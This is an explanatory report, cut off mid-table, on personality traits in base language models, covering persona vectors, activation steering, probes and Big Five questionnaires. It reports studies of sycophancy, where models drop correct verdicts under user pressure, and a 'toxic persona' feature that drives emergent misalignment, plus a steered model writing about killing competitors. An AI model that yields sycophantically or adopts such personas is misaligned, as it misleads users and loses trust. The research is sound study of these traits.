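# Personality traits and occupations in base language models before assistant training

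## What a base model is and what it means for it to have a personality

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, most of it by people, which produces a base model. They then adjust it until it answers questions and follows instructions. This second phase is called post-training, and it produces an instruct model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Most people who have used a language model have only used an instruct model, and have met one polite, helpful character in it. A base model has no such fixed character and can continue a therapist's case notes, a sermon or a murderer's confession, each in a fitting voice. Researchers want to know which traits, occupations and characters a base model has learned from its training text, and whether a helpful AI assistant is among them. The answer would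 help show how much of an assistant's personality comes from post-training and how much was already in the base model.

### Prediction and post-training

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Developers train the model on real text, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log P of that token, which is smallest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task, without mentioning a user or a request, as the question of which tokens are likely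 to come next, supposing that the text comes from the same distribution as the public internet.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used post-training to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an instruct model trained to follow users' instructions. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors also ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The team then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

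Ouyang and colleagues gave both models the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3 continued with more questions and answers, in the voice of a spiritual teacher who says that eating socks means tasting the essence of enlightenment. InstructGPT replied in one paragraph that there was no clear answer, listed some theories and noted the lack of scientific evidence. A web page containing that question is probably a parody, and GPT-3 wrote more parody, so its continuation is not really a failed answer. But the team chose its prompts to make a point and did nothing to put GPT-3 into a question-answering mode. Given another of their prompts, a question about some code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it did answer about half the time over repeated tries. A base model's behaviour is a distribution of possible continuations, so one sample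 reveals little about it.

A model's output also depends heavily on the format of its prompt. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6, an instruct model made by their employer, Anthropic, with "Please write me a poem about cats" but left out the usual chat markers. The model continued the text as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might.

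Base training and assistant training have become less distinct since GPT-3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate versions are all public. Their base training has three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a short stage on long documents. The team included examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the models for post-training. A base model can therefore have seen assistant-like text before assistant training begins, and a finding about a finished Olmo 3 base model may partly reflect its midtraining.

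Post-training has also grown relative to pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, post-training took about 9 of 56 days. Those days include repeated trial runs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the argument from post-training's small scale has probably become weaker, though its conclusion may still be right.

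### Why a predictor of text models its authors

The text that a base model learns from has no single author. It comes from millions of people who contradict one another, and it is full of characters whom those people invented. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy encyclopedia to work out what follows. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A. Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no byline. As a whole the encyclopedia is incoherent. Within an article, however, it pays to work out who is writing, because a believer in A never produces a statement found only in B. The best prediction therefore averages over the possible authors *a*:

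P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next | a, text)

Suppose that A and B are equally large and do not overlap. A believer in A is twice as likely to make any given statement from A as someone who believes everything. After one such statement, the odds are 2 to 1 that the speaker is the believer in A, and after five they are 32 to 1.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier correctly identified the type of author for 98% of new articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token, although the network's training data contained no labels. (An ideal reader of five statements would reach about 97.9%, because one in sixteen believers in everything draws all five from the same set by chance.) When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by believers in A, its output matched such an author 89% of the time.

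Networks that learn from real text can do something similar. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit matched the star ratings, which the network had never seen, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed its value high or low, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews.

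To continue a story, a base model needs to model the characters as well as the author. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, a continuation that depends on his wanting the job and on Linda not knowing he does.

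Andreas claims only that models make such inferences sometimes and approximately. In one GPT-3 sample, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also had a mother who always made it for them. Andreas adds that when the people who wrote a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the network as a whole to believe anything. The beliefs belong to whichever writer the network is modelling at the time. This seems to extend naturally to traits.

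A few months earlier, *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), had drawn the same distinction in more general terms. It compares the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that move under those laws. On this view, a character's failure at a task does not show that the network lacks the ability, just as a student's failing an exam is not a failure of the laws of physics. The essay calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra. It also claims that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis.

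In the comments under *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka called the essay's core thesis wrong, drawing on Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that prediction is a different task from imitation. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Writing such a list is easy, since one can start from the primes, but predicting the factors from the product is very hard, so a perfect predictor would need abilities that the writer never had. Rohin Shah replied that the essay's main claims still hold up, and offered a rule of thumb that is false if taken literally but good as a first approximation: a base model writes what would come next from whatever process in the world most likely produced the text so far. Shah agreed that some readers had gone too far in expecting to find actual simulations inside the network. The weaker version is enough for questions about personality,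 because it requires only that the network carry information about the likely speaker.

Shanahan and colleagues prefer to speak of role play, but they note that an actor studies a part in advance, whereas a base model begins with many possible characters and narrows them down as the text accumulates. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a character in a base model's text is only as definite as the words so far have made it.

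### Three things "the model has a personality" can mean

Researchers use the words "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" loosely. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) state that "persona" has no precise definition yet for language models and that recent work uses it interchangeably with the other three. Their own four personas are evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous, which most people would call traits. Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean a whole character, such as Linda or David. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) construct what they call persona space from 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost.

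In this report, a persona is a character that a model can write as, including its traits, role and manner of speaking. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as agreeableness or cruelty. A role is an occupation or social position, such as therapist, priest or teacher. "Assistant" with a capital letter means the AI character whose turns an instruct model writes in a chat, and lowercase "assistant" means a human one. The established term "persona vector" is awkward because it refers to something that tracks a trait rather than a whole persona.

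Suppose a base model is given the first page of a thriller and writes a cruel villain. Does the model have a cruel personality?

The model may represent cruelty, meaning that its internal state differs between cruel and kind speakers and that this difference affects what it writes next. A villain who stays cruel through several new situations is fair evidence of this, because that consistency is hard to produce without some internal record of what he is like, though stock phrases might be enough for a short passage.

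A stronger claim is that the model shows cruelty by default, when nothing in the prompt calls for it. A villain in a thriller is almost no evidence for this, because the genre already calls for one. A proper test would use openings that leave the speaker's character undecided, sample many continuations and count the cruel ones. The result would still depend on the opening, because a base model has no default speaker. The first line of a forum post will produce a different mix of speakers than the first line of an obituary.

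A stronger claim is that the network itself is cruel and the villain only expresses that cruelty. People tend to interpret a chatbot's threats this way. Shanahan and colleagues grant that such episodes show the base model can support disagreeable characters, but they deny that it has any "true authentic voice" for the episodes to expose. As janus remarks, the ambitious villain who falls through his own hubris is a predictable pattern in stories. The network that writes his schemes will write his arrest just as readily. If the network itself were cruel, one would expect traces of cruelty where no cruel character is speaking, perhaps in plots that favour the villain.

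Marks and colleagues ran a similar test for preferences instead of cruelty. They wrote a user's message that offers two tasks and lets a coin toss decide between them. One is a dice problem, among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other is a plan to poison a city's water, among those it least prefers. The message breaks off just before the result of the toss, so the model continues the user's words rather than speaking as the Assistant. The instruct model had the coin choose the dice problem 88% of the time and the poisoning 1% of the time, and the bias persisted across 50 variants of the message. The underlying base model typically gave each side about 50%.

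It seems that post-training can let a preference spread beyond the character who is supposed to hold it, and that the base model had no such preference to spread. The result covers one kind of preference in one model, and Marks and colleagues themselves doubt that their observations settle much about where an AI assistant's goals reside. For base models, it is still evidence against placing the personality in the network.

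### How researchers look inside a model

A model's activations are more direct evidence of what it represents than the text it writes, such as a villain's dialogue. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each token, typically several thousand per layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and most of the methods below work on that total. A direction is a vector in this space of numbers. Much of the research assumes that some directions correspond to concepts such as cruelty, and that the crueler a text is, the further its activations lie along the cruelty direction.

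A probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. A simple one can be built for a hypothetical model with only two activations per token. Suppose these average (4, 3) over many cruel passages and (1, −1) over many kind ones. Subtracting the kind average from the cruel one gives the direction v = (3, 4), which has length 5, or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. Along this direction, the cruel average scores 4.8 and the kind average −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. A new passage with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is just below the midpoint, so the probe classifies it as kind.

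Steering changes the activations while the model is writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

h ← h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

where h is the activation, μ the average length of activations at that layer, and c the strength of the push. With μ = 4 and c = 0.5, the passage in the toy model moves from (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6). Its score rises to 4.0, well on the cruel side, and the researcher checks whether the text that follows turns crueller.

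A persona vector comes from the same subtraction on real activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompt a base model to write about a character called Alex, who intends harm in one version and is harmless in the other. A second model scores the passages, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and show the intended disposition. They then average the activations for each version and subtract one average from the other.

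A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the later layers of the toy model respond only to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. The probe would work as well as before, but steering along v would not change the text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found similar gaps in real models between what probes could read and how the models answered. Probes could tell true statements from false ones, with and without negation, almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models did not use this information when answering questions about negated statements. Post-training corrected those answers. Probes also did well at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, while the models' own answers often ranked the texts backwards, and post-training made those answers worse on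 average. Neither judgment concerns personality, but a trait could plausibly be readable from a base model's activations without showing up in its questionnaire answers.

Laubrock also found that classifiers based on short runs of words separated the human and AI texts well. A probe for cruelty might likewise detect little more than insults.

Steering gives stronger evidence because it shows that a direction affects the text. It does not establish that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, and strong enough steering in any direction might disturb the output, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran random and shuffled controls. Steering also does not show how the model writes by default, since a model that writes cruelly when steered may rarely do so otherwise.

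Unlike probes and persona vectors, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to name a trait in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each feature and label it. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features are strongly active on pretraining passages in which people behave in those ways, and adding them to an instruct model's activations brings out the same behaviour in the Assistant. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its instruct version, which suggests that post-training keeps many of the base model's concepts. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those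 created by post-training, which would lead researchers to find disproportionately many features from pretraining.

Prefills change only the text given to the model. Base models aren't trained to take turns or follow instructions, so Lu and colleagues supplied the beginning of a self-description, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and let the model finish it. They collected 400 completions for each prefill at each steering strength and had another model sort them by theme. Prefills without steering come closest to measuring what a base model shows by default, but their wording affects the result. For example, "My job is to" implies a speaker who has a job and is probably the sort of person who explains it in writing.

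## How personality traits are represented inside base models

Base models represent some personality traits. For example, their activations differ between cruel and kind characters, and changing those activations changes the text they generate. The most detailed evidence comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Other researchers have trained probes for the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use most (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), but their results are harder to interpret.

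### Extracting a persona vector from a base model

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using instruct models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, tells the model either to show the trait or to avoid it.

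Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the instruction with paired descriptions of a character named Alex. The harmful Alex plans other people's suffering with quiet malice, while the harmless one has a strong ethical compass and is "a natural helper". They also turned each question into the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and had the model continue it for up to 64 tokens. They used five pairs of descriptions and 20 openings for each trait.

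GPT-4.1-mini, an instruct model from OpenAI, judged the continuations and kept only those that scored above 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended character and for coherence.

A made-up example shows why this filter matters. Suppose a model has two activations per token and writes four continuations about the evil Alex. In two of them he keeps the cash, and the activations average (6, 5) and (4, 3). The third is a string of threats without grammar, at (−2, 9). In the fourth he simply returns the wallet, at (1, 0). The filter removes the third for incoherence and the fourth for lack of evil, which leaves an average of (5, 4). If the harmless continuations average (1, 1), the persona vector is

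v = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3).

Without the filter, the evil average would be (2.25, 4.25) and the vector (1.25, 3.25), which mostly reflects the gibberish.

The steering rule from the previous section was h ← h + c × μ × v/‖v‖. Here v has length 5, so v/‖v‖ is (0.8, 0.6). With c = 0.5 and a typical activation length μ of 10, steering adds 0.5 × 10 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) at each token. At an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training), μ might be only 2, and steering would add (0.8, 0.6). Activation lengths change a lot over pretraining, so adding a vector of the same length could ruin the text at one checkpoint and have no effect at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added μ to Chen's formula for this reason.

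To measure the effect, they steered the model on 20 new openings that didn't describe Alex's character. They report the judge's average trait score with steering minus the average without it, so a rise from 2 to 18 is an effect of +16.

### When the vectors appear

After 4.2 billion tokens, Olmo 3 7B could not yet write coherent continuations for any of the four traits. After 12.6 billion tokens, which is within the first 0.22% of the model's training, the researchers could extract vectors for three of them. Steering the same checkpoint with these vectors raised evil by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9.

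The traits then developed differently. Impoliteness became easier to steer, reaching +38.1 by the end of base training. Sycophancy moved between about +7 and +42 with no steady trend and ended at +16.2. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that evil saturates by about 12 billion tokens, but in their results it then doubles to +20.4 by 29 billion and afterwards fluctuates between roughly +10 and +20. Each test used only 20 openings, so I would not read much into differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

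Humour barely emerged. The first vector, from 21 billion tokens into training, had no significant effect, and the finished base model reached only +5.3. The researchers suggest that evil is common online and simple to write, while a joke requires a sense of context that the model was still acquiring. They also steered less strongly for humour (c = 0.3 instead of 0.5), so the comparison is not quite equal. However, the same strength produced +23.3 with a vector from the model after its first stage of post-training, so the weaker steering is probably not the whole explanation.

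To check whether any sufficiently large steering vector could have produced these effects, the researchers also steered with random directions and with vectors built from the same passages after shuffling the labels that marked which ones showed the trait. Both controls had effects near zero at five checkpoints. The real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

It is less certain what the early vectors represent. At 21 billion tokens, the model without steering continued an opening about Alex's business competitors with a dull remark about making things that nobody else could make. When steered towards evil, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them, which the judge scored 89.5 for evil. The vector might represent a malicious character or only push the text towards the subject of killing, and it is hard to tell which from a 64-token continuation.

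The vectors also kept changing through training. Their cosine similarity to the vector from the finished base model started at about 0.3 and rose steadily, with most of the change coming early. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score very close to 0, so 0.3 is a real resemblance, even though the vectors are about 73 degrees apart. The vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel, which suggests that the model may not separate the two traits cleanly.

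Moskvoretskii and colleagues also sorted the evil passages by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in training, while wounded pride and idealism stayed rare throughout. The prompts probably explain some of this pattern, since they describe Alex as enjoying the pain he causes.

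The onset times are upper bounds on when a trait first forms. The method can only detect a trait once the model writes fluently enough to pass the filter, so a vector at 12.6 billion tokens shows that the trait had formed by then, though it may have formed earlier. The paper sometimes calls these times "lower bounds", but its explanation makes clear that the representation could be older. For humour, extraction worked at 29 billion tokens, failed at 38 billion and worked again at 42 billion. It is more likely that too few of the model's jokes passed the filter at the middle checkpoint than that the model lost and regained its representation of humour.

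### Whether the vectors still work after post-training

If post-training builds on traits that the base model already represents, a vector from the base model should also steer the instruct model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this at three stages of Olmo 3's post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, and produces the finished instruct model.

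The table gives the effect of the vectors from the finished base model, in points on the judge's scale.

| Trait | Base model itself | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Finished instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +16.5 | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +16.2 | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | +38.1 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | +5.3 | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

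All four vectors still worked on the finished instruct model, although the humour vector had very little effect. This is good evidence that post-training keeps at least part of what the base model learned about these traits. For evil, a vector extracted from the instruct model had an effect of +19.4, and the base model's vector had a bit more than half that effect.

The researchers also claim that very early vectors transfer to the instruct model, but most of the effects are tiny, even when statistically significant. The evil vector extracted after 12.6 billion tokens raised the instruct model's score by 0.09 points out of 100. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until the base model had read about 3 trillion tokens. Only sycophancy transferred appreciably from the start, raising the score by 4.7 points. The direction that survives post-training therefore seems to develop over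 most of pretraining, although a cruder version appears almost at once.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training suppresses traits mainly at the preference stage. For evil, the steering effect does fall at that stage, but it had risen above the base model's in the stage before. They attribute the rise to trait vectors being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions, but the table shows a rise even when they keep using the base model's vector. Sycophancy fits their conclusion less well, since its largest drop comes during fine-tuning on examples. Comparisons with the base model are rough because the researchers tested the instruct models on chat questions instead of sentences about Alex. For impoliteness, they also changed the layer and strength of the steering.

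### Other kinds of text and a second model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from dialogues that break off just before Alex speaks and from short stories, as well as from descriptions of Alex. They made a fourth vector by pooling all three sources. They then steered the finished Olmo 3 base model with each vector on each kind of text.

| Source of the evil vector | Effect on descriptions | Effect on dialogues | Effect on stories |
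|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Every vector made every kind of text more malicious, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The model therefore seems to represent something about evil that is not tied to one format. Yet the three separate vectors have cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, so there is apparently no single "evil direction" that any reasonable method would recover. Evil may be better described as a group of related directions.

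The effect also varied widely. For descriptions steered with their own vector, the mean change was +11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5. Since scores cannot fall much below the unsteered level of about 1.5, most continuations probably changed little while some became very evil.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual base model with different training data. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so they could not test whether traits appear within the first 0.22%. Vectors for evil and impoliteness already worked at that checkpoint. The sycophancy vector's effect was similar in size to some of Olmo's early results but was not statistically significant until 630 billion tokens.

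Apertus was easier to steer towards humour than Olmo, even though it rarely wrote anything funny when prompted, so the weak humour results on Olmo seem less likely to apply to base models in general. On Apertus, the most effective evil vector for each kind of text was the one extracted from that kind, but this was not consistently true on Olmo. Sycophancy and impoliteness vectors from the finished base model had effects of nearly +30 each on Apertus's instruct version, which were larger than those on Olmo's. The evil vector had an effect of only +4.5, and most evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had even smaller effects.

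The broad result holds in two model families, but both models are small by current standards and the study covers only four traits. Three of these are undesirable, and none is helpfulness or honesty. The harmless Alex, at the opposite end of the evil vector, devotes himself to other people's wellbeing, so subtracting the vector might make a character more helpful. The researchers did not report testing this.

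Another limitation is that a language model served as judge. GPT-4.1-mini both selected the passages used to build the vectors and scored the results, so any quirk in how it scores evil would affect both. Human raters agreed with it about 91% of the time, but they compared only pairs of texts that it had scored very differently (one below 20, the other above 70). More reassuringly, when the researchers switched the judge to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new vectors for the same traits had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals.

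Sparse autoencoders provide some independent support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one that OpenAI researchers trained on the base model of GPT-4o. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. It was also the most effective of the features for steering the post-trained chat model towards misaligned behaviour. This result extends the finding to a large commercial model and links a trait in the Assistant to characters in the training text.

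### Probes for the Big Five

Most work on the Big Five in language models uses questionnaires, but a few studies have looked at activations. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) told 11 open models, including several base models, to answer questions as a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable person. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify which of the three personalities the prompt had requested.

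The probe's score is the reduction in its uncertainty about the answer. With three equally common traits, a perfect probe would score ln 3, or about 1.10. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the average score was 0.41 over the first four layers, 0.92 over the next four and about 1.08 from the thirteenth layer on. The instruct version reached 1.10. Most instruct models scored only 1–3% higher than their base versions in the middle and upper layers, although the gap was larger in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B.

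These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompt says which personality to adopt. A probe might succeed by recovering the word "extraverted" from a few lines earlier. Using a linear probe limits what the probe can compute on its own, but does not rule this out.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used only instruct models and trained probes to sort 60 questionnaire statements by the Big Five trait each one measures. Accuracy levelled off about a fifth of the way through the network, and small models did about as well as larger ones. They suggest that common vocabulary and evaluative language may be enough for this task. A model can recognise that a statement about enjoying parties concerns extraversion without writing like an extravert.

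Ju and colleagues have better evidence that the directions affect what the base model writes, at least for some pairs of traits. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to write with one personality while pushing its activations across the probe's boundary towards another. A separate classifier detected the new personality in 44% of the answers on average. The edit turned agreeable answers into neurotic ones 49% of the time, but turned neurotic answers into agreeable ones only 3% of the time.

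In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, covering the Big Five, empathy, loneliness and other qualities. Each prompt, without naming the trait, gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to respond to an item from another. They tested whether a probe could predict the student's actual answer to that item from the model's activations just before it responded.

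The researchers assembled these predictions into a table of correlations between traits for each of two base models, Llama 3 8B at layer 14 and Qwen 2.5 14B at layer 28. Each table had a correlation of 0.82 with the students' own table. For the instruct versions, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.84. Predictions about individual students were much weaker. In the instruct version of Llama, their average correlation was 0.29, and 78 of 96 were statistically significant.

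The probes also exaggerated the correlations between traits, by a factor of 1.63 in the Llama base model and 1.70 in its instruct version. When the researchers shuffled the instruct model's activations between students, the factor fell to 0.25, so the probe was using information about individual students. But in a test on artificial data with known correlations, the probing method itself inflated them by a factor of up to about 1.5 when the data were noisy, which makes the exaggeration weak evidence about the models.

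The good match might also come from the probe rather than the model. The probe is trained on the students' real answers, so it can learn that lonely students tend to be less extraverted even if the activations only record the loneliness answers in the prompt and don't link the two traits.

Hsu and colleagues therefore ran another test in which a probe could not supply the connection. They computed a direction for each of 16 qualities by subtracting the average activations for low questionnaire answers from those for high ones, much as Chen and colleagues did. If the model organises traits as people do, traits that go together in people should have similar directions, and opposed traits should have opposite directions.

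The larger instruct models partly passed this test, and the base models did not. Agreement with the human pattern was 0.66 for the instruct version of Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.13 for its base version. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.37 for the instruct version and −0.06 for the base version. None of the seven base models exceeded 0.14. Small instruct models did no better than the base models, but their directions were too unreliable for a score near zero to mean much.

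This finding is compatible with the persona vectors in Olmo 3, because a base model could have a usable direction for each trait without arranging the directions in the human pattern. The prompts also differed. Hsu and colleagues gave base models a long questionnaire in Chinese with instructions to answer as a particular person, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote theirs as text for the model to continue. A more natural prompt might reveal more structure. But the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B handled the questionnaire format well enough that its answers reproduced and even exaggerated the human correlations, so unfamiliar prompts are probably not the full explanation.

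I think the Big Five evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that base models carry information about these traits from the middle layers onward, and that changing the activations can change the personality a reader would see. It remains open whether base models organise the traits as human psychology does, though the one direct test suggests that they do not.

### Represented traits and usual behaviour

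Even in instruct models, finding a trait in the activations is easier than using it to control the text. Harada and Hamada switched a probe's reading to a chosen trait more than 80% of the time in the best cases, but the same changes shifted the model's written labels by at most about 50%. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) found Big Five directions in the instruct model Llama 3.3 70B, using answers it gave in the role of 406 fictional characters. Steering along these directions reliably changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but had limited influence on open-ended writing.

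A base model can also represent a trait long before it readily shows it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured sycophantic behaviour at 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, including those of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus-8B. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They supplied the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had a user either disagree or make a neutral remark.

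At the end of Olmo's main pretraining stage, the model abandoned the verdict 24 percentage points more often when a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. This difference rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, where the data include instructions. Yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a working sycophancy vector in a checkpoint nearly six trillion tokens earlier. In Apertus, the difference was still 10 points at the end of base training and rose to 27 only with supervised fine-tuning. Some of Olmo's jump may come from a better grasp of dialogue, and another model, K2-Horizon, gave way to users from its first public checkpoint. The gap between when the vector appears and when the behavior does is therefore not universal, but it is large in the two models for which there are also persona vectors.

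Evil shows even more clearly that a base model can represent a trait without usually expressing it. Without steering, the finished Olmo 3 base model scored between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100 for evil on neutral openings. Adding the vector from stories raised its score on dialogues to about 27. The model had learned a good deal about how malicious people talk, but it seldom wrote that way unless prompted or steered to.

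## What personality tests of base models show

Researchers have mostly studied the default traits of base models by giving them questionnaires designed for people. The answers are hard to interpret because they change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, and because different tests give conflicting results.

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five traits. Open people are imaginative and willing to try new things, conscientious people are organised and self-disciplined, extraverts are outgoing and energetic, agreeable people are kind and cooperative, and neurotic people are prone to anxiety and other negative emotions. Some tests also cover the Dark Triad, three socially harmful traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and low empathy).

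### Giving a questionnaire to a text predictor

A base model may respond to a question with another question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual solution, which is to format the item like an exam question that ends with "Answer:". Researchers then take the probability of each answer letter as the next token and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. This always produces an answer, even if the model was very unlikely to write any of the letters.

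Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, used a version of this method for TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice items on the Big Five and the Dark Triad. In one item on openness, someone at a country fair asks how to make the most of the visit. Two of the options suit an open person and two do not. The researchers present each item in two orders and average the results. With invented probabilities, it might go like this:

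| Option | Suits an open person | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to artists at their booths | Yes | A: 0.40 | B: 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Visit the best food stalls | No | B: 0.30 | A: 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Join a craft workshop | Yes | C: 0.18 | D: 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Watch the main stage | No | D: 0.12 | C: 0.20 | 0.16 |

The artists' booths get the highest probability in the first order and the food stalls in the second, largely because this model gives the letter A extra probability whatever it stands for. On average the food stalls are narrowly ahead, so the item counts as a low-openness answer, although the two open options have a combined probability of 0.48. A model's score for a trait is the percentage of items on which a high option has the highest average probability, so choosing at random would give about 50.

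### From GPT-2 to TRAIT

In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-2 and to BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They rewrote the items as sentences such as "I am {blank} the life of the party" and compared how probable each sentence was when the blank was filled with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". Every score was within 26 percentile points of the human median. GPT-2, for example, scored at the 73rd percentile for conscientiousness and the 25th for agreeableness.

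Caron and Srivastava suggested that the models had picked up the mix of personalities in their training text. Middling scores are weak evidence for this, because a model that always chose "sometimes" would score 20 out of 40, about the human median for extraversion. The researchers also note that the frequency of the five adverbs in the training text could bias the scores.

Their more informative result is that the scores moved easily. Putting a single answered item before the test, such as "I am never the life of the party", tended to shift the scores in the expected direction. The correlation between expected and actual shifts was 0.54 for GPT-2 and 0.40 for BERT. After a correction for models repeating the answer they were given, it was 0.40 for GPT-2 and 0.25 for BERT. When the context was a real person's description of themselves, the models' scores correlated with that person's own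 test results by up to 0.48.

Lee and colleagues built TRAIT partly because chat models refused to answer about half the items on human questionnaires. They used GPT-4 to help expand 71 questionnaire items into everyday scenarios. In 97.5% of a sample, two reviewers with psychology training correctly identified which options were meant to indicate a high or low level of the trait. The table gives average scores for five base models across three prompt templates, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

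| Base model | Agreeableness | Openness | Neuroticism | Psychopathy |
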